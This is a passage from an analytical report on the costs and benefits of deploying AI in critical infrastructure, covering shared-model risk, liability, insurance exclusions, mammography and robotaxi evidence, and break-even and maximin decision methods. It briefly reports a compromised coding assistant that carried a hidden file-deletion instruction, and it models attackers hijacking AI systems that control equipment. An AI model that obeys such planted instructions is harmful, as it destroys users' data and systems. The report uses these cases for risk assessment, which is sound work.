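Each utility's own analysis subtracts the same $400,000 in both cases, so the board couldn't use it to tell which case it was in. The industry's record might also mislead them. If the weaknesses were independent, ten years without a single compromise would be very unlikely at a 1% risk, so a clean record would be good evidence that the true risk was well below that. But if the utilities shared a flaw, there would be a 90% chance of the same clean record even at a 1% risk.

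Real systems lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers sometimes model this by attributing a fraction of all failures to a common cause. If only a tenth of each utility's 1% annual risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance of losing all 100 at once is still one in a thousand a year. That is about 13,000 times the chance of losing ten or more if failures were independent.

A mass failure would also cost each utility more than its own analysis assumes. After a storm, utilities borrow crews and spare equipment from their neighbours, but in a mass failure the neighbours would need these themselves. If all 100 utilities needed a new generator in the same month, manufacturers could not supply them all, and the 180-day outage would become much longer. An operator that suspects a shared flaw should therefore raise its own damage estimate, even if it counts only its own losses.

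### How much operators already share

Nobody knows how close critical infrastructure is to the shared case. ARI notes that a few companies build the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run), and that their training data overlap substantially. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it makes correlated failures more likely. The security chiefs in Clinton's study reported that there is no way to see how heavily their sectors depend on the same models, cloud platforms and data sources. RAND Europe describes similarly limited visibility in Britain, where it is working with the government's AI Security Institute on indicators of how exposed and how well prepared each sector is.

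The Amazon Q incident of 2025 suggests how widely a single attack could spread. According to ARI, the compromised coding assistant had 964,000 installations when it carried an instruction to delete files, and only a syntax error stopped the instruction from running. Not every installation represents a separate user or a critical system, but the altered product reached a very large number of computers through its normal distribution channel.

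Buying from different developers gives limited protection, because many attacks in the 2026 competition worked on several companies' models. A mechanical interlock adds more variety than a second language model, because an attacker cannot defeat it with the same text.

Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks in the United States. AI also depends on infrastructure, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI that a utility planned to use to restore power. The Carnegie paper compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. The comparison is a reasonable warning about timing, but it does not show how large the new losses will be.

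### Losses that the operator does not pay for

A private business case also omits damage to others. Suppose that wrecking the generator costs the operator $40 million and its customers, including a hospital and a water company, another $100 million, while a successful attack on the limited version costs customers $5 million. If p is 0.5% for both versions, the full version is worth $600,000 a year to the operator and the limited one $390,000. After subtracting customers' expected losses, the full version is worth only $100,000 a year and the limited one $365,000. An operator that correctly calculates only its own costs and benefits would therefore choose the full version, even though the limited one is better for the region.

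A second problem arises when one firm's weakness exposes another. *Interdependent Security* (Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, 2003) analyses this problem and includes the example of an airline that carefully screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not. In such cases, a firm that buys protection also benefits other firms, but it has no reason to count that benefit, and the protection is worth less to it when the others are unprotected.

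Suppose 19 utilities connect their AI systems so that a compromise at one reaches all the others. Each unprotected utility has a 2% chance per year of being attacked directly and compromised. A compromise costs every utility $10 million, and each can suffer that loss only once a year. A utility can prevent direct compromises of its own system for $150,000 a year, but an attack can still reach it through a partner.

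If the other 18 have protected themselves, protection saves the last utility 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, which is more than the $150,000 it costs. If none of them has, there is a 30.5% chance that an attack will arrive from a partner anyway. Blocking direct attacks then helps only in the other 69.5% of cases and saves about $139,000, which is less than the price. Each utility can therefore reasonably refuse to pay. If they all do, each faces an expected loss of about $3.2 million a year, which all 19 could have avoided by paying $150,000 each.

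Once four of the 19 protect themselves, protection saves each of the others about $150,700, which makes it just worth buying. Each additional utility that buys protection makes it more attractive to the rest. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, and it means that a regulator or a large customer may need to persuade only a few firms. The model assumes that firms know these probabilities, but the information available about AI attacks is poor. A utility could not tell a saving of $139,000 from one of $151,000, so a clear requirement would probably work better than a precisely calculated subsidy.

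### Liability and regulation

If the hospital and the water company could recover their $100 million in court, the operator would have to include it in D. American law already does some of this. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the organisation attacked is typically the one held liable. For example, several government bodies sued Change Healthcare after its data breach. Courts did not hold the software company SolarWinds liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its product, and it is unsettled whether AI developers are liable for what their models do. Surnow writes mainly about attacks carried out with AI, but a utility whose purchased model was hijacked would face much the same uncertainty.

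Liability is limited by what an operator can pay. An operator with $60 million in assets cannot pay $140 million, so it has little financial reason to care about the last $80 million. Proving fault may also be difficult. Clinton's security chiefs said that investigators cannot yet reliably reconstruct what information an AI system had and how its owner had configured it when it made a decision.

If the developer were liable, one company would have to account for all 100 failures that the shared flaw could cause, as a single $4 billion risk. The developer is also the only party that can repair the model. But it does not control whether a utility connects the model to a generator, and making it pay for all the damage would give the utility less reason to install an interlock. Dividing liability according to what each party controlled seems fairer, though it would mean longer lawsuits.

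Regulators can instead require damage limits before any losses occur. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency and its own security standards. The security chiefs preferred incentives that vary with risk over uniform rules. They warned that requirements written for large companies can drive small providers out of the market, which would leave even more customers dependent on the same few suppliers. Requiring operators to report which models they use would cost less and begin to show how much they rely on the same ones.

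Pendleton and colleagues propose that federal and state governments and companies make AI in infrastructure safer by applying the practices already established for new technology. They want this done now, before AI is so deeply embedded that mistakes become too expensive to fix, and argue that the current investment boom can cover the cost.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

An insurer covering all 100 utilities would see the risk of simultaneous losses, which each utility misses on its own. Suppose it promises each utility $40 million. If their weaknesses are independent, it receives four claims or fewer in 99.7% of years, so $160 million in reserve is nearly always enough. If they share a flaw, it needs $4 billion because all 100 could claim at once. If holding capital costs 5% a year, each utility's share is $80,000 in the independent case and $2 million in the shared one. Adding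 the $400,000 expected loss brings the premium to $480,000 or $2.4 million. The full version would still be worth having at the lower premium, but the higher one would be three times what the system earns.

Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that insurance depends on losses being largely independent, a condition that cheap attacks on widely shared weaknesses undermine. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry can absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

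By late 2025, several large American insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, released three exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that the broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under general liability policies. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further and covers any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

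Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it, but the insurer may not have done so. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the ISO wording or something broader, but Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. A lawyer quoted by Jergler said in July that how widely the exclusions are used might not be known until policies came up for renewal. The filings show what insurers want to be able to refuse, but they are weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover.

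Cyber insurance policies, by contrast, mostly do cover AI failures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, but they often cap the payout, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once, as could happen when those customers share a flaw. In December 2026, *When AI Goes Rogue*, by the law firm Stewarts, found that AI exclusions were not yet common in cyber policies. Exclusions for state-sponsored attacks were common, however, and a hostile state may be the attacker that a power company fears most.

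A few insurers, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell dedicated AI cover for risks such as poor model performance and false outputs, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy covering agents that exceed their authority, including claims for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law warns that some dedicated policies exclude systems the customer cannot explain, and that others cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. If a vendor replaces the named model in an update, the operator could lose its cover without noticing.

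Insurers have little information with which to price AI risk. Reuters cites the scarcity of past claims, and an executive at the insurer Mosaic called AI outputs "too much of a black box". But the exclusions do not prove that nobody can price the risk, since an insurer may exclude a risk so that it can sell cover for it separately. The exclusions also cover accidents and copyright claims as well as attacks.

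The dedicated policies show only that insurers will accept a small, capped part of the risk. Suppose an insurer charges the generator operator $20,000 a year for $500,000 of cover and expects to pay out half its premiums in claims. That implies a 2% yearly chance of a full claim. The operator cannot use 2% as its p, because the figure includes accidents and probably a margin for the insurer's ignorance. The operator would also still bear $39.5 million of a $40 million loss.

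Even when premiums are partly a guess, insurance could reduce losses if insurers charged less to operators with interlocks and tested backups. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that firms adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that these practices then become industry standards. Insurers can't offer that incentive if they exclude AI from coverage altogether. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an OECD.AI article, urges them to encourage good practice instead of excluding AI.

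Governments have stepped in before when insurers would cover only part of a risk. Artzt and deVadoss point to nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would offer unlimited cover for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and had the government cover losses above what private insurers would pay, up to that cap. Companies could then build reactors even though no one had established how likely a serious accident was, and the public carried much of the risk.

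## What is lost by not adopting AI, and what the alternatives are

The generator operator has so far compared each version of the AI system with business as usual, which counts as zero in the calculation. But under business as usual, the generator still costs $4 million a year in downtime and $2 million in maintenance, and attackers can still break into the plant's older computers. If the operator turns down a system that would have earned $0.4 million a year, that $0.4 million is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a decision-maker gives up.

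The opportunity costs of not adopting AI are easy to overlook. If a hijacked AI wrecks a generator, there will be an investigation and somebody may lose their job, but nobody investigates a breakdown that an AI system would have prevented if the operator had bought it. A manager who wants to avoid blame may therefore reject AI too often, and in a hospital this harms patients.

### Benefits measured without an attacker

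Some of the strongest evidence of AI's benefits comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot possible cancers.

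| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening is no more than 20% worse on that measure, but not to show that it is better. Together, the figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

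The trial measured ordinary screening, and none of its reported outcomes involves deliberately altered images. Suppose an attacker altered some of the images so that AI-supported reading found only half as many cancers in them as two radiologists would have. By a rough calculation, the overall gain would disappear once the attacker had altered about 37% of all images. Few attackers could alter that many images one at a time, but a tampered software update could affect every image at once.

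The evidence on driverless cars covers a longer period but is less rigorous, because nobody assigned journeys at random. In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than the company's benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and that human drivers would have had about 1,026.

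This is Waymo's own analysis, but it agrees with earlier published work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to country roads.

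These studies did not test the cars under attack either. Any crash that somebody caused by manipulating a car during those 270 million miles should be in the totals, but we can learn little from them about attacks that nobody has tried yet. When Kusano and colleagues extended their study to 56.7 million miles, they found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Comiter's attacker with a roll of tape would also strike at intersections, so an attack of that kind could reduce the benefit where it is greatest.

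Even so, attacks would have to cause a lot of harm to cancel the benefit. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they prevent about 620 injury crashes a year. If one attack on the whole fleet caused 5,000 injury crashes (an invented figure), such attacks would have to succeed about once every eight years to cancel that benefit. This comparison counts all injury crashes equally, although an attacker would probably aim for severe ones.

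### The argument that waiting is dangerous

In the University of Maryland white paper *The Deferral Trap* (2026, summarised in SC Media's *The deferral trap*), David Mussington, a former senior official at CISA, argues that critics of AI adoption wrongly treat the present situation as stable. In his view, attackers are already inside critical infrastructure, and AI is making them more capable. He argues that organisations that wait for better rules fall further behind every month and lose the chance to learn how to supervise AI and to influence the standards for it.

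Mussington (2026) has good evidence that the threat is getting worse. Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China, entered American infrastructure networks to prepare for possible disruption, and hackers linked to Iran have attacked industrial controllers connected to the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Mussington's paper, *The Harness Gap*, reports that the model produced 181 working exploits in one test on the Firefox browser, compared with two for the previous model. Mussington argues that restricting one model will not hold attackers back for long, because they can already do most of the same work with freely available models and some supporting software.

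A worsening threat is a reason to adopt AI only if the AI reduces the losses. Suppose attacks on the plant's older computers cause an expected loss of $0.5 million a year, and a defensive AI tool that costs $0.3 million a year would prevent 40% of that loss. Attackers then start using AI, which raises the expected loss without the tool to $1 million a year and the yearly probability of a successful attack on the generator system from 1% to 2%.

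| System | Net benefit per year before attackers use AI | Net benefit per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive tool | −$0.1m | $0.1m |
| Generator system, limited version | $0.38m | $0.36m |
| Generator system, full version | $0.4m | $0 |

The defensive tool becomes worth buying, while the full generator system loses all its value. The generator system doesn't protect the older computers, so the operator suffers the extra losses there whether or not it buys the system. Mussington's argument is therefore much stronger for AI that defends networks than for AI that controls equipment. The example may overstate the value of even the defensive tool, because it ignores attacks on the tool itself. If the tool can lock accounts or change firewall rules, attackers will want to control it.

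Official advice also favours defensive uses. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate said that AI agents could greatly increase what cyber defenders can do, but its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends using AI to strengthen existing security practices, not to replace them. Some of the weaknesses on Mussington's list also have cheaper remedies. For example, an operator can disconnect an industrial controller from the public internet without any AI.

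Mussington is probably right that people learn to supervise AI by using it. But the generator operator's engineers could learn from the limited version, or from a trial on old plant data, without giving the AI control. Adoption can also erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails, as CISA and its partners warn. The point about standards applies mainly to large organisations, since a small utility has little influence over them whether or not it adopts AI.

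Waiting also has benefits. Products can become safer within months, as Anthropic's browser agent apparently did between May and September 2026. An operator that waits may learn more about attacks before committing.

Mussington supports only "governed adoption", in which a person must exercise judgement before anyone acts on an important output, and independent records show what the AI did. The generator operator could meet the first condition with the limited version but not the full one. An economic model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* supports a similar approach. In the model, firms with weak controls and large possible losses deploy less AI than would be best, because the most valuable uses require giving the AI more access and authority. Better controls would let such a firm gain more from AI without exposing itself as much.

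### Adopting AI for the wrong reasons

Organisations can also adopt AI too early. Comiter's Belfer Center report compared the rush to AI with the arrival of the internet and social media, when people also ignored basic problems in their haste. Many organisations are now under more pressure to adopt it. Bochman writes in *AI Guardrails #2* that retiring workers, ageing equipment and huge repair backlogs make generative AI feel "less like a choice and more like a necessity" for water utilities.

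A shortage of workers is a legitimate reason to value automation more highly, but it also leaves fewer people to check the AI's work and take over when it fails. It can therefore raise both the benefit B and the damage D. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* similarly argues that rules for governing AI assume public institutions will have the staff and reliable infrastructure to enforce them for years, though these often fail first under stress. An analyst who counts the savings on wages but assumes full supervision is counting the same employees both as savings and as supervisors.

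The analysis should count pressure from rivals only when it causes a real loss. A bank suffers such a loss when customers leave for a competitor with faster AI services. A regional power company whose customers cannot switch supplier loses nothing when another utility buys a more advanced system, even if its managers feel left behind.

### Comparing AI with the best alternative

Organisations usually have alternatives to AI besides keeping their current process. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they pursue a newer and more complex AI system. The comparison should cover security, safety, performance, complexity and cost, and whether the organisation can maintain the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add, in their 2026 guidance on AI agents, that an organisation may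 be able to reduce or eliminate a low-value process instead of automating it. For example, before a utility uses an AI agent to write a weekly report, it should check whether anyone reads the report and, if not, stop producing it.

The generator operator might have two conventional options. It could install an alarm system that warns engineers when vibration or temperature passes a fixed limit, or hire another maintenance engineer.

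| Option | Net benefit per year if p is 0.1% | If p is 1% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Another engineer | $0.17m | $0.17m | $0.17m |
| Conventional alarm system | $0.35m | $0.35m | $0.35m |
| Limited AI version | $0.398m | $0.38m | $0.30m |
| Full AI version | $0.76m | $0.40m | −$1.2m |

With the alarm system on the list, the operator can no longer adopt the limited version without a closer estimate of p. That version earns only $50,000 a year more than the alarm system before attack losses, and it is the worse choice if p is above 2.5%. The full version beats business as usual as long as p is below 2%, but it beats the alarm system only if p is below about 1.1%. (Attackers could tamper with the alarm system's sensors too. The example assumes that the AI would use the same sensors, so that this risk is equal for both.)

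The operator may need some of the conventional equipment even if it buys the AI. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. If the operator keeps the alarm system for this purpose, it should credit the AI only with savings beyond those from the alarms.

A well-designed study compares AI with a serious alternative from the start. The Swedish trial did this by having two radiologists read every mammogram in its control group, so a hospital can read the result as a comparison between AI and more staff. Standard double reading takes nearly 80% more reading work than the AI-supported method, which means a hospital with too few radiologists could not easily choose it. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, said the time AI saves might shorten waiting times for patients.

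The serious alternative to a driverless car is a new human-driven car with driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven cars. They had 88% and 86% fewer property damage claims, respectively. The latest human-driven cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, but most of Waymo's advantage remained.

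### Old computers in the nuclear command system

The American nuclear forces show how an organisation can benefit from keeping old technology, and what it loses by doing so. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System sends emergency messages to those forces. In 2016 it still ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks, according to GAO's *Information Technology*. Comiter cited security as the reason for keeping such equipment. A Pentagon spokeswoman gave New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) a simpler reason, that "it still works". Security may have been an advantage of the old system but not the main reason for keeping it.

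In June 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage, as Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. It kept the computer but was looking for a replacement, according to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*. The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks* reported that the Pentagon had earlier planned to replace the whole system by 2020. The Space Force is also modernising nuclear communications by satellite, but Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award* covers that programme's mission-planning software, not a new computer for the old system.

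The officer in charge of the system defended its age in The Washington Times (2019): "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." This is too strong, since an insider or a tampered spare part can compromise a computer that has no internet connection, but isolation does remove the routes that a remote attacker would normally use. Keeping the old system also meant relying increasingly on obsolete parts, which GAO said were hard to find. The Air Force eased that problem by replacing only the disks, without connecting the computer to the internet.

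## Deciding without a reliable probability

Tests, incident records and insurance prices leave the generator operator with a wide range for p, the yearly probability of a successful attack. The operator can still make progress by reversing the calculation. Instead of estimating p and then working out the net benefit, it works out how high p would have to be for the net benefit to disappear, and asks whether the true value is likely to be above or below that. This is called break-even analysis:

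**break-even probability = yearly net benefit before attack losses ÷ damage from a successful attack**

The full version, which can run the generator itself, has a break-even probability of 2% a year (0.8 ÷ 40). The limited version, which only advises an engineer, has one of 20% (0.4 ÷ 2). If an attack on the full version also hurt customers and neighbouring utilities, bringing the total damage to $400 million, its break-even probability would fall to 0.2%.

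To compare the two versions, the operator divides the difference in benefit by the difference in damage. This gives 0.4 ÷ 38, the 1.05% threshold from earlier. The threshold holds only if attackers succeed equally often against both versions.

The limited version's break-even value of 20% is well above the operator's range for p, which is 0.1% to 5%. The full version's break-even values, 2% and 1.05%, are both within that range. For the full version, the operator can use break-even analysis to identify what it would need to find out, but not to decide what to do in the meantime.

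### Break-even analysis in American security rules

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, recommends this method when an agency cannot put a money value on an important cost or benefit. In 2003 guidance quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), OMB tells analysts to ask how small the unpriced benefits, or how large the unpriced costs, would have to be for a rule's net benefit to fall to zero. OMB replaced this guidance in 2023, but the government reinstated it in January 2025.

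Security agencies especially need break-even analysis. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) reports that security rules mostly did not undergo the cost-benefit analysis required of other major rules, partly because the probabilities and consequences involved were so poorly understood. When the government wanted to require new documents at land borders, RAND analysts judged the data on benefits inadequate for a full analysis, so they combined a break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk.

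In a more recent example, the TSA, the agency responsible for transport security, proposed cybersecurity requirements for railways and pipelines in November 2024. For each sector, it divided the rule's yearly cost by the damage from one serious incident.

| Sector | Yearly cost of the rule | Assumed damage per incident | Incidents the rule must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight rail | $98.2m | $1bn | One every 10.2 years |
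| Passenger rail and public transport | $125.7m | $1bn | One every 8 years |
| Pipelines | $83.7m | $2bn | One every 23.9 years |

The TSA assumed that a widespread pipeline disruption would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day, so the $2 billion incident is a shutdown of one or two days. If an incident caused $20 billion in damage, the pipeline rule would need to prevent only one every 239 years. The TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs. That may be right, but the table alone cannot establish it, because it contains no estimate of how often such incidents would happen without the rule.

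The table also does not compare the rule with a cheaper one. The agency had considered requiring only basic steps, such as a cybersecurity coordinator, incident reports and a response plan. These would cost about $12 million a year in total, compared with $308 million for the rule. The additional $296 million a year is worth spending only if the rule's additional measures prevent enough further damage.

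The US Coast Guard (2025) did not put a money value on the benefits of its cybersecurity rule for ships and ports, which costs about $139 million a year. It could not project how many attacks would occur without the rule, how much harm they would do, how many the rule would stop, or what companies would have done anyway. But it cites a 2017 attack that cost one global shipping company nearly $300 million, so the rule would roughly break even if it prevented a loss of that size about every 26 months. It also cites a study that counted 46 successful attacks with a significant impact on shipping worldwide from 2010 to 2020. The study did not define "significant", so the count doesn't show how many losses were near $300 million.

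### When the threshold is far from anything plausible

The clearest results from break-even analysis come from work on terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked whether the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security since the attacks of September 2001 was worthwhile. Their formula allows for the fact that a security measure removes only part of the risk:

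**break-even number of attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (damage per attack × share of risk removed)**

They assumed that the new spending removed 45% of the risk and that a typical successful attack would cost $100 million. The result is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded, more than four a day. Both assumptions favoured the spending, as did the cost figure, which left out private companies' expenses and the time passengers lose at airports.

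In a later version, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) assumed that the spending removed 50% of the risk. To justify its cost, there would then have had to be 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which they valued at $500 million. By comparison, the public record showed 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in about twelve years, with 19 people killed. The threshold is so far above that record that judging the spending doesn't require a precise attack rate. The case is much closer for the FBI's counterterrorism work alone, which cost $3 billion a year and which they credited with removing 90% of the risk, because its threshold was about six or seven such attacks a year.

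One objection is that the spending itself kept attacks rare. The 2011 article argues that American deaths from terrorism would have had to be 35 times higher to approach one in 100,000 people a year, the level it treats as unacceptable. It also notes that by 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the chance of a successful attack on the property below one in 30,000. The premium is weaker evidence than it looks, because a federal programme shared the insurers' largest losses, which would have lowered the price.

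The same method is of little use for extreme events. A nuclear explosion in central Manhattan might cost $5 trillion, and the break-even rate for that in the 2014 table is about one every 33 years. There is no record to compare this rate with. Mueller and Stewart write that their approach "does not of itself make the decision", and this is especially true when a threshold falls in the middle of the range that experts consider possible.

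Break-even analysis also does not in itself address whether a rule will bring the expected benefits, as the National Academies point out. For the generator, the $0.8 million assumes the system meets its target of 25% less downtime. If the system earned only $0.5 million a year before attack losses, its break-even probability would fall from 2% to 1.25%.

The right threshold is still 2% when some attacks are unlisted, as long as no attack could cost more than $40 million, because the p in the formula covers every successful attack. But it is hard for the operator to judge whether p is above or below that threshold, because all of its evidence is about attacks somebody has already tried.

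### A choice between two possible attack rates

Suppose some of the operator's advisers think p is 0.1% because nobody has attacked such a system yet, while others think it is 10% because criminals will soon discover how much a hijacked generator is worth. Decision theorists call each of these possibilities a state. The table shows the yearly result of each choice in each state, in millions of dollars, leaving out the conventional alarm system for now.

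| Choice | If p is 0.1% | If p is 10% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.76 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 3.4 |
| Limited version | 0.398 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.362 |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

Regret is the difference between what the best choice would have earned in a given state and what the actual choice earned. If p turns out to be 10%, the operator who bought the full version loses $3.2 million. The best choice would have earned $0.2 million, so the operator's regret is $3.4 million.

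An operator willing to assign a probability q to the 10% state can still calculate expected values. The full version is then worth 0.76 − 3.96q, and the limited version 0.398 − 0.198q. Here q is a prior, a probability assigned before seeing further evidence. Several priors may be defensible, so the operator can try a range of them.

| Likelihood that p is 10% | Full version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
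| 1% | $0.72m | $0.40m |
| 5% | $0.56m | $0.39m |
| 9.6% | $0.38m | $0.38m |
| 20% | −$0.03m | $0.36m |
| 50% | −$1.22m | $0.30m |

The full version has the higher expected value only if q is below about 9.6%. At that value of q, the expected attack rate is 1.05%, the same threshold as before. If all the advisers put q below 5%, or all put it above 20%, the operator can decide without resolving their disagreement. The range of estimates helps less when it spans the 9.6% threshold, as when some advisers say 2% and others say 30%.

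This approach assumes that the advisers' priors are informative. Unlisted attacks affect the result only if the advisers increase q to allow for them, and the method provides no basis for choosing the size of the increase.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Some decision rules use no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best known, the maximin rule, in the 1940s. Under this rule, the decision-maker takes the choice whose worst result is best. In the generator table, the worst results are −$3.2 million, $0.2 million and zero, so the operator buys the limited version.

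Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, partly because he thought maximin was too pessimistic. Under this rule, the decision-maker picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is again the limited version, with a largest regret of $0.362 million.

The two rules can lead to different decisions because minimax regret counts missed benefits as much as losses, while maximin compares only the options' worst outcomes. Suppose the limited version earned only $0.1 million a year before attack losses, leaving a gain of $0.098 million in the low state and a loss of $0.1 million in the high one. An operator using maximin would reject AI altogether, because zero is better than a possible loss of $0.1 million. An operator using minimax regret would still buy the limited version. Its largest regret would be $0.662 million, compared with $0.76 million for rejecting both versions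 and missing the full version's earnings if attacks turned out to be rare.

The conventional alarm system produces the same split without any change to the figures. It earns $0.35 million whatever p is, which is more than the limited version's worst result of $0.2 million, so it is the maximin choice. But its largest regret is $0.41 million, so the limited version remains the choice under minimax regret. Here an operator who follows maximin gets a guaranteed result and gives up very little compared with the limited version, at most $48,000 a year.

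Both rules avoid probabilities about the states, but they depend heavily on which states the analyst lists, so an analyst can steer the result by making the worst state worse. The 10% state was a guess. If the highest possible p were above 20%, the limited version would lose money in that state, and a maximin operator choosing from the original three options would reject AI. A minimax regret operator would switch at about 58%. If the analyst listed "an attack succeeds" as a separate state, with p at 100%, the limited version would lose $1.6 million and both operators would turn it down.

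The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote at length, objects more broadly that worst-case thinking replaces an assessment of what is likely with whatever people can imagine. He adds that it can support opposite conclusions. In his example, building a nuclear power plant could lead to a meltdown, and not building it could leave the country short of power. This is a good objection to arguments that mention the worst case of only one option, but it is weaker against maximin, which requires the analyst to find the worst case of every option, including doing nothing.

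Maximin makes most sense against an opponent who is trying to cause the worst result. The operator's opponents may have other goals. A criminal who wants a ransom, for example, may prefer to leave the generator intact.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision between the others, a flaw that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. In the case where the limited version earns only $0.1 million, minimax regret favours it over rejecting AI. Suppose a vendor then offers a defensive tool for the plant's other computers that would lose $1 million a year if attacks are rare and gain $1 million if they are common, and the operator can afford only one purchase. The tool's largest regret is $1.76 million, so the operator won't buy it. However, its availability raises the largest regret of the limited version to $1.1 million and that of rejecting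 everything to $1 million, so the operator now rejects the limited version too.

Neither rule accounts for attacks that are missing from the table. If an unknown kind of attack could do more damage than the table allows, the table's worst results and regrets are wrong. Firmly limiting the possible damage, for example by keeping the AI disconnected from the controls, therefore matters more under these rules than getting better information about attackers.

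### Using a range of probabilities

The operator usually knows something about p, and maximin wastes that knowledge. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a compromise in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a whole set of priors, calculates the expected value of each choice under every prior in the set, and judges each choice by the lowest of those values:

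**V(choice) = lowest value, over all priors in the set, of Σ (probability of state × result in that state)**

The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest V. Suppose the operator is confident only that q, the probability that the attack rate is 10%, is between 2% and 30%. The lowest expected value is −$0.43 million for the full version and $0.34 million for the limited one, so the operator buys the limited version. If better evidence narrows the range to between 2% and 8%, the lowest expected value is $0.44 million for the full version and $0.38 million for the limited one, so the operator buys the full version. Under maximin, the operator would not buy the full version however good the evidence became.

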